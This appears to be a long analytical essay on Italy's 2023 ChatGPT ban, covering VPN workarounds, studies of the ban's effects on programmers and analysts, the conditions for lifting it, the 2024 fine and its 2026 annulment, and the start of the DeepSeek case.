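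The block therefore mainly affected people who knew only the ChatGPT website, since programmers could reach the same model by another route within minutes. The developer was worried about "that part of the population that doesn't know the workarounds" and cannot write code. From the Garante's point of view, this was perhaps the right group to reach, because it included most children and most people who did not know that OpenAI trained on their conversations.

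### Whether the open routes defeated the order

By default, OpenAI trained on conversations from the website but not on data sent through the API, and it kept this distinction when ChatGPT returned. According to the Garante's final decision, the training opt-out that OpenAI described to it on 28 April appeared in an FAQ on data usage for "consumer services".

The open API therefore mattered more for some of the Garante's four allegations than for others. It did little harm with respect to training on users' conversations, because an Italian who switched from the website to a program built on the API moved to a service that by default did not train on what they wrote. The compliance-software company iubenda reports that Guido Scorza, one of the Garante's four members, said in an interview that the authority was mainly worried about data used to "train the algorithm". For new conversations,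 closing the website and leaving the API open was consistent with that worry.

No geoblock could remove the text already scraped from the web or correct the model's false statements about people, so closing the API to Italy as well would not have helped with either problem.

The small sites may have been worse than ChatGPT at protecting children and informing users. OpenAI's API did not check the age of people using a customer's app, so any check was up to the site's operator. The operator could also store conversations before passing them to OpenAI, whatever OpenAI promised about its own copy. A user who moved to such a site had to trust both OpenAI and the operator, who might be a hobbyist without a privacy policy.

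### An oversight or a narrow target

Several people on the forum thought the regulator had overlooked the other ways to reach the model. The developer doubted that the officials knew what an API was or were aware of Bing. There is some support for this view, since the Garante relied on media reports without first questioning OpenAI, and the API was only four weeks old. Two of the four allegations, about the training data and about false answers, also apply to the model however people reach it, so a regulator that wanted to act on those two would have had little reason to stop at one website.

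The alternative is that the Garante targeted a single consumer service and succeeded. The data breach had happened on ChatGPT, anyone could sign up for it without an age check, and OpenAI collected its users' conversations for training. The order named only ChatGPT, so OpenAI was entitled to keep its service for developers open. One forum user expected the API and Bing to be safe because the order never mentioned them.

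The Garante's later conduct fits this second explanation better. It knew about the API by 11 April but did not extend the limitation to cover it. When it formally charged OpenAI with infringements in January 2024, it again confined the case to processing through ChatGPT as of 30 March 2023. If it had left out the API only because it did not know about it, it could have corrected this on either occasion.

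None of this proves that anyone at the Garante considered the API before issuing the order. The officials most likely targeted ChatGPT because it was the product people were using and writing about, and later saw no need to go further.

The Italian regulator would have found it harder to act against Bing's chatbot, because Microsoft has its main European establishment in Ireland and the Irish regulator would ordinarily have handled the case.

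## Checking whether people stopped: VPNs, Tor and the studies of Italian programmers

OpenAI published no figures on how many people in Italy stopped using ChatGPT during the ban or how many kept using it through a VPN. Researchers have looked for evidence of both in Google searches, Tor network statistics, code published by programmers and the work of financial analysts.

### How many users Italy had

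Judging whether a rise in VPN use was large requires knowing how many Italians used ChatGPT before the ban. On 20 April 2023, with the ban still in force, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that there was no reliable data on how far ChatGPT had spread in the economy.

UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users and 13 million daily visitors worldwide in January 2023. Italy has about 1% of the world's internet users, so if ChatGPT was as popular there as elsewhere, it had roughly a million monthly users and 130,000 daily visitors in Italy. Both Italian figures are probably too low for the end of March, because use was still growing.

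The data breach of 20 March provides a separate, rough estimate of the number of paying subscribers in Italy. OpenAI wrote to 440 people there about the breach. If all of them were subscribers, and the breach affected 1.2% of subscribers in Italy, as it did elsewhere, the country had about 37,000 subscribers. The true number was probably lower, because the fault lasted from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Italian time, when Italians were at work and many Americans were asleep, so it probably affected a larger share of subscribers in Italy.

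### Searches for VPNs

To estimate how many more Italians looked for a VPN because of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky built a comparison for Italy from the other EU countries in their data, a method known as synthetic control. Comparing Italy with its own past could mislead, because some other event in early April might have raised interest in VPNs all over Europe. Comparing it with a single neighbour has a similar problem.

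The version they used has a statistical model that identifies movements shared by several countries and estimates, from the three weeks before the ban, how strongly Italy tended to follow each one. The model then uses data from the other countries after 31 March to project what would have happened in Italy without the ban. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference between this projection and the real figure.

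On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52.2 percentage points above the projection. The gap shrank over the next three days, and the average for the working week was 20.6 points. The points are on Google's index of a topic's share of a country's searches, which is scaled to the highest value in the chosen period. Google publishes this index instead of search counts, so the 52.2-point gap, about half the scale, does not directly show how many people searched.

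Kreitmeir and Raschky left out weekends because they were mainly interested in work, so they missed 1 and 2 April, when the keenest users would already have been looking for a way around the block. People would have stopped searching whether they had found a VPN or given up, but Kreitmeir and Raschky took the quick decline in searches during the week as a sign that people had found one.

The evidence linking the rise in VPN searches to ChatGPT itself is fairly strong. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a later study of Italian programmers, also found that searches for "VPN" rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level once OpenAI reopened the service.

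### A calculation from VPN installs

Installing a VPN is a stronger sign of intent than searching for one. The VPN company AtlasVPN reported an average of 4,213 installs a day in Italy in March 2023. On four days around the start of the ban, the number was 121%, 404%, 359% and 270% above that average. The extra installs come to

4,213 × (1.21 + 4.04 + 3.59 + 2.70) ≈ 48,600,

or about 49,000 in four days.

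This is about 5% of the guess of a million monthly users, but well over a third of the guess of 130,000 daily users. The daily figure may be more relevant, since someone who opened ChatGPT once a month had little reason to install a VPN. But we can't conclude that a third of regular users got round the block, because one person may have installed a VPN on both a phone and a laptop, and some people may never have used theirs to open ChatGPT. The count also leaves out people who already had a VPN or installed one later in the month.

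AtlasVPN also had a commercial interest in reporting soaring demand, because it sold VPNs. The Google data support the timing it reported but cannot confirm its numbers.

### Tor

Tor publishes daily estimates of its users in each country, which makes it easier to study than commercial VPNs. Most people connect to the network through an ordinary relay, whose address is public. Others use a bridge, an entry point that Tor does not list publicly, so employers and internet providers find it harder to notice and block the connection.

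Using the same constructed comparison, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that in the first working week of the ban, about 9% more people in Italy used Tor bridges than projected. If the ban had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time. The number of ordinary Tor users was only 0.6% higher than projected, which is indistinguishable from no change.

They suggest that people chose bridges to make ChatGPT less likely to block them, but this doesn't fit how Tor works. A bridge hides the use of Tor from whoever runs the user's local connection. OpenAI saw only the last machine in the chain, whose address is public whether or not the user came in through a bridge. A bridge would have helped someone in an office that blocked Tor, but most people at home would have gained nothing from it.

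Some Italians may have used bridges anyway, because they had read that bridges were better at getting around censorship. The result could also be due to chance, since only one of the two Tor measures changed. Tor is slow and many websites reject its traffic, so it was probably a minor route to ChatGPT compared with VPNs.

*Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (Kikuchi, 2024) also seems to bear on access but is of little use. It draws on records from the Open Observatory of Network Interference, whose volunteers test their own connections for signs of censorship. Kikuchi looked at the daily count of one technical test in Italy and took a fall in the count as evidence that users had lost access. But that test looks for equipment that tampers with web traffic as it crosses a network, and OpenAI's geoblock used no such equipment. The paper also dates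 the ban from 27 March to 11 April, which is the period over which Kreitmeir and Raschky collected data for their first paper. ChatGPT was still open for the first four of those days.

### Programmers: the first result

If programmers relied on ChatGPT and actually lost access to it, their work should have changed. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, records and timestamps every public action by its users, and many users state where they live. This makes programmers much easier to study than, say, students or translators.

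The studies of GitHub all use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that 20% of Italian programmers publish code on a typical day before the ban and 17% after it, while in France the share falls from 22% to 21%. The share falls by three percentage points in Italy and one in France, so the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of two points. France's higher level does not matter, because the method compares only the changes. It assumes that without the ban, activity would have changed by the same amount in both countries. A holiday in only one of them could break this assumption.

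In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. According to their abstract, Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had lost time looking for a way round the block.

The result behind this is much narrower than "output" suggests, because it covers only releases, the finished versions of a program that a developer packages for others to install. About 2.4% of users in the relevant group published a release on a given day. After the ban, the Italian figure fell by 1.2 percentage points, or half that rate, relative to the other countries. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Their total activity did not fall, and users who listed no organisation showed no clear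 change on any measure.

The estimate also rests on few events. The group included about 960 Italians, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points over two days means about 23 fewer occasions on which an Italian user published a release. The margin of error runs from a fall of roughly a tenth to a fall of roughly nine tenths. A release often follows weeks of work, and a developer can easily put it off for a day or two.

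### The 2024 version

In June 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one. It covers 36,358 users, adds Spain to the comparison countries and compares four working days before the ban with four after it. The main measure is whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, such as submitting code, closing a reported problem or publishing a release.

On this measure, they found no clear effect of the ban on Italian users as a whole. Those who joined before 2017, whom they call experienced, also showed no general change. These users did close fewer reported problems, but the evidence for this weakens after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Users who joined in 2017 or later became 8 to 9% more likely to do any work on a given day, which the paper rounds to about 10%. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes.

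Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that the ban helped less experienced programmers because ChatGPT gives confident wrong answers, and these programmers lose time when they don't spot the mistakes. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

There are reasons to be careful with this. An account opened in 2017 was six years old by the time of the ban, so many of the "less experienced" were hardly beginners. None of the three definitions of output shows a significant rise at the usual 5% level after the correction for multiple tests. The result on accepted changes does survive the correction, but another check in the paper casts some doubt on it. When Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier, the newer Italian accounts did worse on accepted changes, by about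 half as much as they improved in the real ban. The week before the ban may simply have been a bad one for them, in which case part of the later improvement was a return to normal.

The two versions differ mainly because they measure different things. Releases are rare, while more than a fifth of users did some productive work on an average day. The second version counts releases together with much more common actions, so 23 missing releases would not noticeably change its results. It also covers a longer period, has over four times as many users and divides those users differently. The findings on older accounts are at least compatible, since the fall in releases in the first version came mainly from users who had joined before 2016.

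The results also depend on the statistical model. The main estimates in the second version allow Italy and the comparison countries to follow separate straight-line trends, estimated from only eight days of data. When Kreitmeir and Raschky drop these trends, Italian users as a whole seem to have become about 5% more active after the ban.

### "Beyond Code" and the opposite result for beginners

Bonabi and colleagues thought a few days was too short to judge software work, which goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks: eight before the ban, four during it and four after. To make the comparison fairer, they matched the Italians with French and Portuguese users whose earlier activity was similar.

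They found that Italian programmers made 6.4% fewer contributions during the ban, counting new projects, code submissions and proposed changes. The number returned to normal afterwards. Italians also started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages, although this estimate is less certain. Reviews, problem reports and discussions did not change during the ban but were 9.6% above their earlier level in the four weeks after it.

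The effect on productivity came from beginners. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, contributions fell by 15.2% and did not fully recover within four weeks of ChatGPT's return. More experienced users showed no significant change.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
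| Italy compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period of the ban covered | Two working days for the main result | Four working days | All four weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of contributions per week |
| Main result | Down about 50% among users listing an organisation | No clear change overall | Down 6.4% |
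| Newer accounts | No significant change (joined after 2016) | Up 8 to 9% (joined in 2017 or later) | Down 15.2% (newest quarter) |

The disagreement about newer programmers may have more to do with how each study defines a beginner than with the length of the window or the measure of activity. People who joined GitHub in 2022 may have depended on ChatGPT in a way that people who joined in 2017 did not. The longer window does not explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues also report a fall of 8.7% for Italian users as a whole in the first week alone, which includes all four of the days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no general change. One team counted contributions while the other checked whether a user did anything at all, but that difference is not enough either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts and still found an increase among newer accounts.

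Holidays may also explain some of the measured loss. *Beyond Code* estimates the Italian shortfall at about 8% in the first week of the ban, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. If programmers had steadily adapted, the shortfall should have kept shrinking. The first week led up to Easter, and the fourth contained 25 April, a national holiday that fell on a Tuesday in 2023, so many Italians could take the Monday off too. The study adjusts for official working days in each country, but not for the extra days off that people take around public holidays.

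The evidence that beginners' output fell is somewhat better than the evidence that it rose, because it comes from more users and a much longer baseline, but it is not strong enough to settle the question.

### What VPN use does to these estimates

All three papers compare people in Italy with people elsewhere, and some of the people in Italy still had ChatGPT. Suppose a share *c* of users get round the block at no cost to themselves. The ban has no effect on their work, so the average effect across all users is

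measured effect = true effect × (1 − *c*).

*Beyond Code* found a 6.4% fall. If one in five programmers used a VPN, *c* is 0.2 and the true fall among those who lost access was 6.4 / 0.8, or 8%. If half of them did, it was 12.8%. Programmers who had never used ChatGPT dilute the result in the same way. If only half of Italian programmers used it, and a quarter of those got round the block, the ban affected 37.5% of the sample, and the average fall among those affected was about 17%.

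This is why Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their results as a lower bound. It also makes a finding of no effect hard to interpret, because nearly everyone may have had a VPN, few programmers may have used ChatGPT for the work they put on GitHub, or ChatGPT may have made little difference to them. Neither team could see which programmers used a VPN, so neither could estimate *c*.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by looking separately at the first week, when they expected few people to have adopted a VPN. But data on searches and installs suggest that interest in VPNs was highest in the first days. The measured fall was 8.7% in the first week and averaged 6.4% over the month. If nobody had a VPN in the first week and VPN use was the only reason for the difference, about a quarter of programmers were getting round the block on average over the month. However, the margins of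 error on the two estimates overlap so much that the real figure could easily be zero.

The formula also fails if getting round the block takes effort. Someone who spends Monday morning comparing VPNs has access by the afternoon but has lost half a day's work. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper explained the drop in releases this way. If that explanation is right, part of the measured loss came from people who got round the ban.

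Effortless VPN use can shrink the ban's measured effect towards zero but cannot reverse it, so it does not explain why one team found that newer programmers did worse without ChatGPT and the other found that they did better.

### Share prices and financial analysts

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied how the ban affected share prices. They sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or speed up, and compared these companies with European ones of similar size and profitability in the same industries. During the ban, shares in the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than shares in the less exposed ones. The effect was largest for smaller and newer companies. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

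This is far too much to be the value of four weeks' lost work. If investors value a company at fifteen times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit should cost it about half a percent of its value, and no company lost all its profit because of the ban. The prices of exposed companies also showed no notable rebound in the two months after ChatGPT came back. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban damaged investors' confidence in these companies' longer-term prospects in Italy, perhaps because of uncertainty over privacy rules. That is possible, but other bad news for Italian technology companies in April 2023 would look the same in the data. Either way, the result has little bearing on how many people stopped using ChatGPT.

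People's writing can provide evidence that they used ChatGPT, because it favours certain words. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, had ChatGPT polish thousands of scientific abstracts written before its launch, and trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals. They applied the program to new papers from countries with and without legal access, and found more signs of ChatGPT where OpenAI did not offer it. They treat Italy as a restricted country from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Four weeks is very short for this method, though, since a scientist who posted a paper in mid-April might have polished it in March.

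Financial analysts publish reports and profit forecasts within days of new information about a company, and analysts in several countries often cover the same company. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied tools that detect AI-generated text to analysts' work in the published version of *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. They found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban and issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and that forecasts became less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-generated, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause.

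Detection tools often misjudge individual texts, but they can still pick up a change in the average if their error rate is about the same before and during the ban. The study is therefore the most direct evidence that some regular users in Italy stopped, or at least cut back.

Access to VPNs may also help explain why analysts seem to have been more affected than experienced programmers. Bertomeu and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that employees may not be allowed to use a VPN on a company network, especially at listed companies with strict security rules. Many of the programmers who publish open code on GitHub work for themselves or for small firms, and can install whatever they like.

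## Lifting the block: the conditions of April 2023, the later fine and its annulment

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April 2023, seventeen days after the Garante told the company what it had to change. OpenAI made most of the changes in that time, but it and the Garante were still arguing about the rest months later. The Garante fined OpenAI in 2024, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026.

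### The terms of 11 April

The talks took about a week. After a video meeting on 5 April, OpenAI sent letters on 6 and 7 April. At a hearing a year later, OpenAI said that these contacts had led to a letter of commitments, and that the letter had led to the Garante's decision of 11 April. If so, OpenAI probably proposed some of the conditions itself, which would help explain how it met them so fast.

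In its letter of 6 April, OpenAI mentioned both contract and legitimate interest as its legal basis. In its final decision, the Garante called this reference confused and took it as a sign that OpenAI had not thought the matter through. OpenAI replied that it relied on contract only for providing the service, not for training.

In decision no. 114, the board suspended the limitation instead of revoking the order. The suspension would take effect as soon as OpenAI carried out seven measures, and the board added two more with later deadlines. OpenAI did not have to wait for the Garante to check its work and vote again, so in practice the company decided when it had done enough. The Garante kept the right to step in again if the results were inadequate, urgently if necessary.

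The nine measures were also binding orders in their own right, which the Garante issued under Article 58(2)(d) of the GDPR. That article lets an authority order a company to bring its processing into line with the regulation by a given date. OpenAI could not have avoided all of the measures by staying out of Italy, because several of them related to people who had never used ChatGPT.

| | What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI reported |
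|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it trains on their data and what rights they have | 30 April | A privacy policy that covers training, with help pages |
| 2 | Give people in Italy, including non-users, a way to object to training on data that OpenAI got from others | 30 April | An online form for objections and deletion requests, and an e-mail address |
| 3 | Give them a way to have false statements about themselves corrected or, if that is technically impossible, their data erased | 30 April | Research on correction continues; people can use the same form or address |
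| 4 | Show the notice to new users before they sign up, and to existing users when they first return | 30 April | Links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and a pop-up window for existing users |
| 5 | Stop relying on contract for training on users' data and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
| 6 | If it chose legitimate interest, let users in Italy easily object to training on their data | 30 April | An opt-out form |
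| 7 | Put all users in Italy through an age gate that turns away anyone who gives an age under 18 | 30 April | A gate that turns away under-13s and asks those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| 8 | Submit a plan for age verification that keeps out under-13s, and older minors without a parent's consent | Plan by 31 May, in use from 30 September | Five options on 31 May; choice of the company Yoti on 29 September |
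| 9 | Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | On 15 May: an interview, newspaper advertisements, a web page and a planned video |

### What had changed when ChatGPT returned

OpenAI sent its report on measures 1 to 7 on 28 April, two days early, and reopened ChatGPT the same day. Italian users posted screenshots of a button to confirm their age, with links to the new policy, according to *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023). The pages OpenAI sent to journalists were in English, and a spokeswoman did not immediately respond when Chan asked whether there were Italian versions.

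The most useful change was probably the objection form. OpenAI confirmed at its hearing that people who did not use ChatGPT originally had no way to opt out of training, and that it added one after the Garante intervened. The new notices were also useful, since the old policy contained no information for non-users.

The opt-out for users was less of a change. According to OpenAI, users had been able to refuse training on their conversations since the launch by writing to support, and since February 2023 through an online form. The Garante made OpenAI display this choice more prominently. Measure 5 required even less change, because a company can name a different legal basis without changing how it uses the data. The Garante did not decide at this stage whether legitimate interest was an adequate legal basis.

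OpenAI met measure 3 more in form than in substance. A language model doesn't store a separate record for each person that someone could edit. When someone reports a false statement, OpenAI tries to correct it with further training. If that fails, it filters the model's output so that the person's information no longer appears, and it excludes the data when training later models. Decision no. 114 allowed erasure where correction was impossible, but filtering the output doesn't erase the data from the current model. The person can stop ChatGPT from repeating a false claim about them but may not be able to get it to give the right answer.

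Measure 7 required OpenAI to reject everyone who declared an age under 18, but OpenAI's age gate admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed. OpenAI in effect applied the looser rule that the Garante had set for the permanent system in measure 8 from the start. Under either rule, a ten-year-old could get in by entering an earlier year of birth. The Garante allowed the gate to remain and in 2024 counted it in OpenAI's favour.

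### The dispute over the information campaign

People whose names OpenAI had scraped from web pages had no particular reason to visit its website and read the new notice. The campaign was the only one of the nine measures likely to reach them.

On 15 May, the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had complied. That day's *La Repubblica* carried an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, which partly covered how people could keep their data out of training. OpenAI had also bought space in the print editions of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa* and put up a web page for users. It proposed an educational video that the Garante would publish through its own channels. OpenAI had not agreed the content with the Garante, and it did not report any use of radio or television.

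The Garante objected strongly three days later and asked for a new plan. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante replied that the newspaper and television plans fell short of what it expected and would hardly reach the intended public. It could not judge the social media plans from what OpenAI had sent. It also refused to let OpenAI use the Garante's logo.

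OpenAI later called the episode a misunderstanding. It had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, no marketing department, and just over a month to prepare a national campaign. These are fair points about the quality of the campaign, but OpenAI could have sent the Garante a draft without a marketing department.

When the campaign was due, ChatGPT had been open in Italy for seventeen days, and the Garante had given up its best means of pressure on OpenAI. It could have imposed the limitation again, but it would have struggled to justify closing a popular service over OpenAI's choice of newspaper advertisements. Instead, it added the failure to its list of charges.

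### Age verification through Yoti

OpenAI met the first deadline for age verification but tried to leave the choice of method to the Garante. On 31 May it listed five possibilities, including Italy's public digital identity system, credit cards and an outside company, and noted that Europe had no common position on the subject. The Garante replied that OpenAI had to choose. On 29 September, the day before the checks had to start, OpenAI said it had picked Yoti, a company that verifies ages online.

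After a short trial, OpenAI settled on three age checks. A user could take a selfie from which software estimated their age, scan an identity document, or have Yoti check a credit card in their name. Yoti sent OpenAI only a session number and the result, so OpenAI never saw the photo or the document.

This check was much stronger than asking for a date of birth, but it had weaknesses. OpenAI put the error of the selfie estimate at 1.79 years, enough to mistake a 12-year-old for a 13-year-old, and a child could borrow a parent's card. OpenAI also adopted the system only for users in Italy. If it identified them by IP address, a teenager who used a VPN to get round the block in April would have been able to get round the age check in the autumn the same way.

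OpenAI argued that neither the GDPR nor Italian law required age verification and that it had complied with measures 7 and 8 voluntarily. The Garante disagreed, but it did not penalise OpenAI over the Yoti system. Its charge concerned the period before the block, when ChatGPT did not check users' ages.

### The fine of November 2024

The Garante formally charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024 and reached its decision on 2 November. It fined the company 15 million euros and found that all the infringements were negligent rather than deliberate.

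Nine million euros of the fine was for three failings that the Garante treated as one course of conduct: OpenAI could not show that it had settled on a legal basis before launching ChatGPT, it had not properly informed people, and it had not checked ages. Another 5.68 million euros, more than a third of the total, was for the failed information campaign. The remaining 320,000 euros was for not reporting to the Garante the data breach that had set off the affair.

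The fine came to 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover of about 948 million euros. The company's rapid growth had raised the legal maximum for the more serious infringements from 20 million euros at the time of the block to about 38 million. The Garante reduced the fine to reflect the changes made since April 2023. It gave little weight to the main infringements having lasted only four months, because they had ended only when it issued its emergency order.

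In the same decision, the Garante put ChatGPT's monthly users in Italy at 1.8 million in March 2023, nearly twice the rough estimate of a million. The roughly 49,000 extra VPN installs at the start of the ban therefore equal less than 3% of monthly users.

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new campaign, this time for six months, with content the Garante would approve in advance. The Garante had never used this power before, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within sixty days, but it went to court instead.

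Even without the annulment, the decision would have left the hardest questions open. The Garante did not rule on whether a company can rely on legitimate interest to train a model on scraped personal data, or on its original allegation that ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the GDPR's accuracy rule. It considered both matters ongoing and sent them to Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

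### Why the Garante kept part of the case

Ireland's data protection regulator had become OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, twenty days after the Garante issued its charges. The Garante expected a challenge on this point and answered it at length in its decision.

The Garante argued that it could still judge what OpenAI had done in Italy before 15 February 2024, when the company had no establishment in the EU. A 2019 EDPB opinion had said that pending cases move to the new lead authority when a company sets up in the EU, but the Garante read this as applying only to infringements still going on at that point. In its view, an infringement that had already ended stayed with the authority that was competent when it happened.

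The data breach supports this argument best. OpenAI had until 23 March 2023 to report it. OpenAI Ireland did not exist until the following day, and the Irish commission did not recognise it as OpenAI's establishment in the EU until almost eleven months later. Ireland therefore seems to have had no connection to the failure to notify the Italian authority.

The Garante was less consistent about the other charges. To show that the infringements were over, it said that the missing notices and age checks were infringements completed on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched. When it calculated the fine, it treated the same infringements as lasting until 30 March 2023. Both dates are well before February 2024, so the inconsistency does not defeat the argument, but it suggests that finished and continuing infringements are not easy to tell apart.

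### The Rome judgment

OpenAI asked Rome's ordinary court of first instance to annul the fine and the six-month campaign, or at least to reduce the fine (judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). It did not ask the court to review the block of March 2023. The sixty-day deadline for challenging that order had passed long before.

On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on the condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full 15 million euros. Filing the appeal had already automatically suspended the campaign. A single judge, Damiana Colla, annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026.

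She starts from the lead-authority rule in Article 56 of the GDPR, which covered ChatGPT because the service affected people in several EU countries. But the GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that opens its first EU establishment while a national case is under way.

Colla used the EDPB's 2019 opinion to fill this gap. She accepted that the opinion is not binding legislation but considered it an authoritative guide. The EDPB had written that a pending case goes to the new lead authority, which continues it in cooperation with the other authorities concerned. Competence becomes fixed only when an authority adopts a final decision. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, calls the interpretation of this part of the opinion the crux of the ruling.

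The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024, but from 15 February it had to hand the file to Ireland, so by November it no longer had the power to decide.

Colla then rejected the Garante's distinction between finished and continuing infringements. The EDPB had written that the questions in its opinion "mainly" concerned continuing infringements. She read this to mean that the problem usually arises with such infringements, but that the rule also covers others. She also argued that if competence depended on the type of infringement, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the right authority had acted, and several authorities could end up with parts of the same case. This case had already been split in that way, since the Garante had kept some of the charges and sent others to Dublin.

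Both sides had also invoked the principle that an act is governed by the law in force when it takes place, but they disagreed about which act counted. Colla found the Garante's reliance on this principle irrelevant, because only the facts had changed, not the law. She noted that other European authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland after February 2024.

Finally, she found that no exception allowed the national authority to act without the lead authority. The exceptions cover cases that affect people in only one country, urgent provisional measures, and cases that the lead authority declines to take.

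Colla decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so she did not rule on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether it should have reported the breach to Italy or whether the fine was too high. By contrast, a court in Luxembourg that annulled a fine of 746 million euros against Amazon a few days earlier largely upheld the regulator's findings that Amazon had broken the GDPR.

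The judgment also casts no doubt on the block itself. OpenAI had no lead authority in March 2023, and Colla accepted that the Garante could still lawfully open proceedings ten months later.

### Whether anyone can still judge the launch

The most detailed criticism comes from Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they argue that the judge took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. They doubt that an Irish establishment gives the Irish authority power over conduct that ended before the establishment existed.

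If they are right, a company could launch a service across the EU without an office there, wait for regulators to investigate, and then open a subsidiary to end all the cases at once. Their example is DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and faces separate investigations by about a dozen authorities. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication, calls this a playbook for non-EU companies.

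One reply to the first part of their argument is that, according to the EDPB, a transferred case continues under the new lead authority, which would make no sense if that authority could not look at anything that happened before it took over. This is much easier to accept for an infringement that is still going on, such as false statements about people, than for a report that was due on one particular day in March 2023. The EDPB's task force on ChatGPT seems to have seen a difference too. A footnote to its 2024 report said that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements. Colla did not discuss this footnote, which supports the Garante's reading.

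This strategy would be harder to follow than it sounds. The EDPB requires an establishment to be a real and lasting operation, so a letterbox company is not enough. A company would also have to get its establishment recognised before any authority reached a final decision. It would then have a permanent regulator with power over its European business, whereas a company with no presence in the EU can more easily ignore a regulator.

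Observers disagree about how much of a threat the Irish commission poses. The privacy group noyb says that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has announced against large technology companies, according to PPC Land. But the commission has changed what companies do without fining them. In 2024 it got Meta to pause, for almost a year, its plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts. It also took X to court over the use of posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

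Christakis and Monga think the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice. That would be the best way to settle it, because a judge in Rome cannot bind the authorities of other countries.

### What the lead-authority rule leaves to Italy

The Garante could probably still block ChatGPT in an emergency. Article 66 of the GDPR lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months, even when another authority leads the case. The 2023 block lasted four weeks, well within that limit. The Garante would have to show real urgency, though, and its case for urgency was the weakest part of its 2023 order. It also could not follow the block with its own fine, as it did with OpenAI.

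The annulment matters less if the aim is to change a service quickly. The threat of a continued block got OpenAI to add its notices, objection form and age gate in seventeen days, while the fine took another eighteen months and has so far brought in no money. The Cross-Border Data Forum also credits the ban with concrete changes to ChatGPT that no fine had forced. But without a ruling on the merits, other companies have learned little about what the GDPR requires when they train a model.

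The court published its full reasoning on 28 May 2026. A week later, PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, but mentioned no appeal. It is unclear how far the Irish commission has got with the matters it received from Italy. As of March 2026, no other authority in Europe had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT.

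## When the provider refuses: DeepSeek in Italy

OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italy within a day of the Garante's announcement, so the Garante never had to enforce its order. In January 2025 the regulator used the same power against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot run by Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and its subsidiary Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence. The companies replied that European data protection law did not apply to them. They removed their app from the Italian app stores but left the website open.

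### Three days in January

People in Italy could open DeepSeek's chat page from 2 November 2023, according to a decision by AGCM (2025), Italy's competition and consumer protection authority. The chatbot became widely known only after DeepSeek released a phone app worldwide on 15 January 2025. Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* reports that by the end of that month, the app had topped Apple's download charts in the United States and other countries.

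On 28 January the Garante asked both companies what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what they had used to train their models and, if they had scraped the web, how they informed the people concerned. The companies had 20 days to answer, according to the Garante's press release, *IA* (2025).

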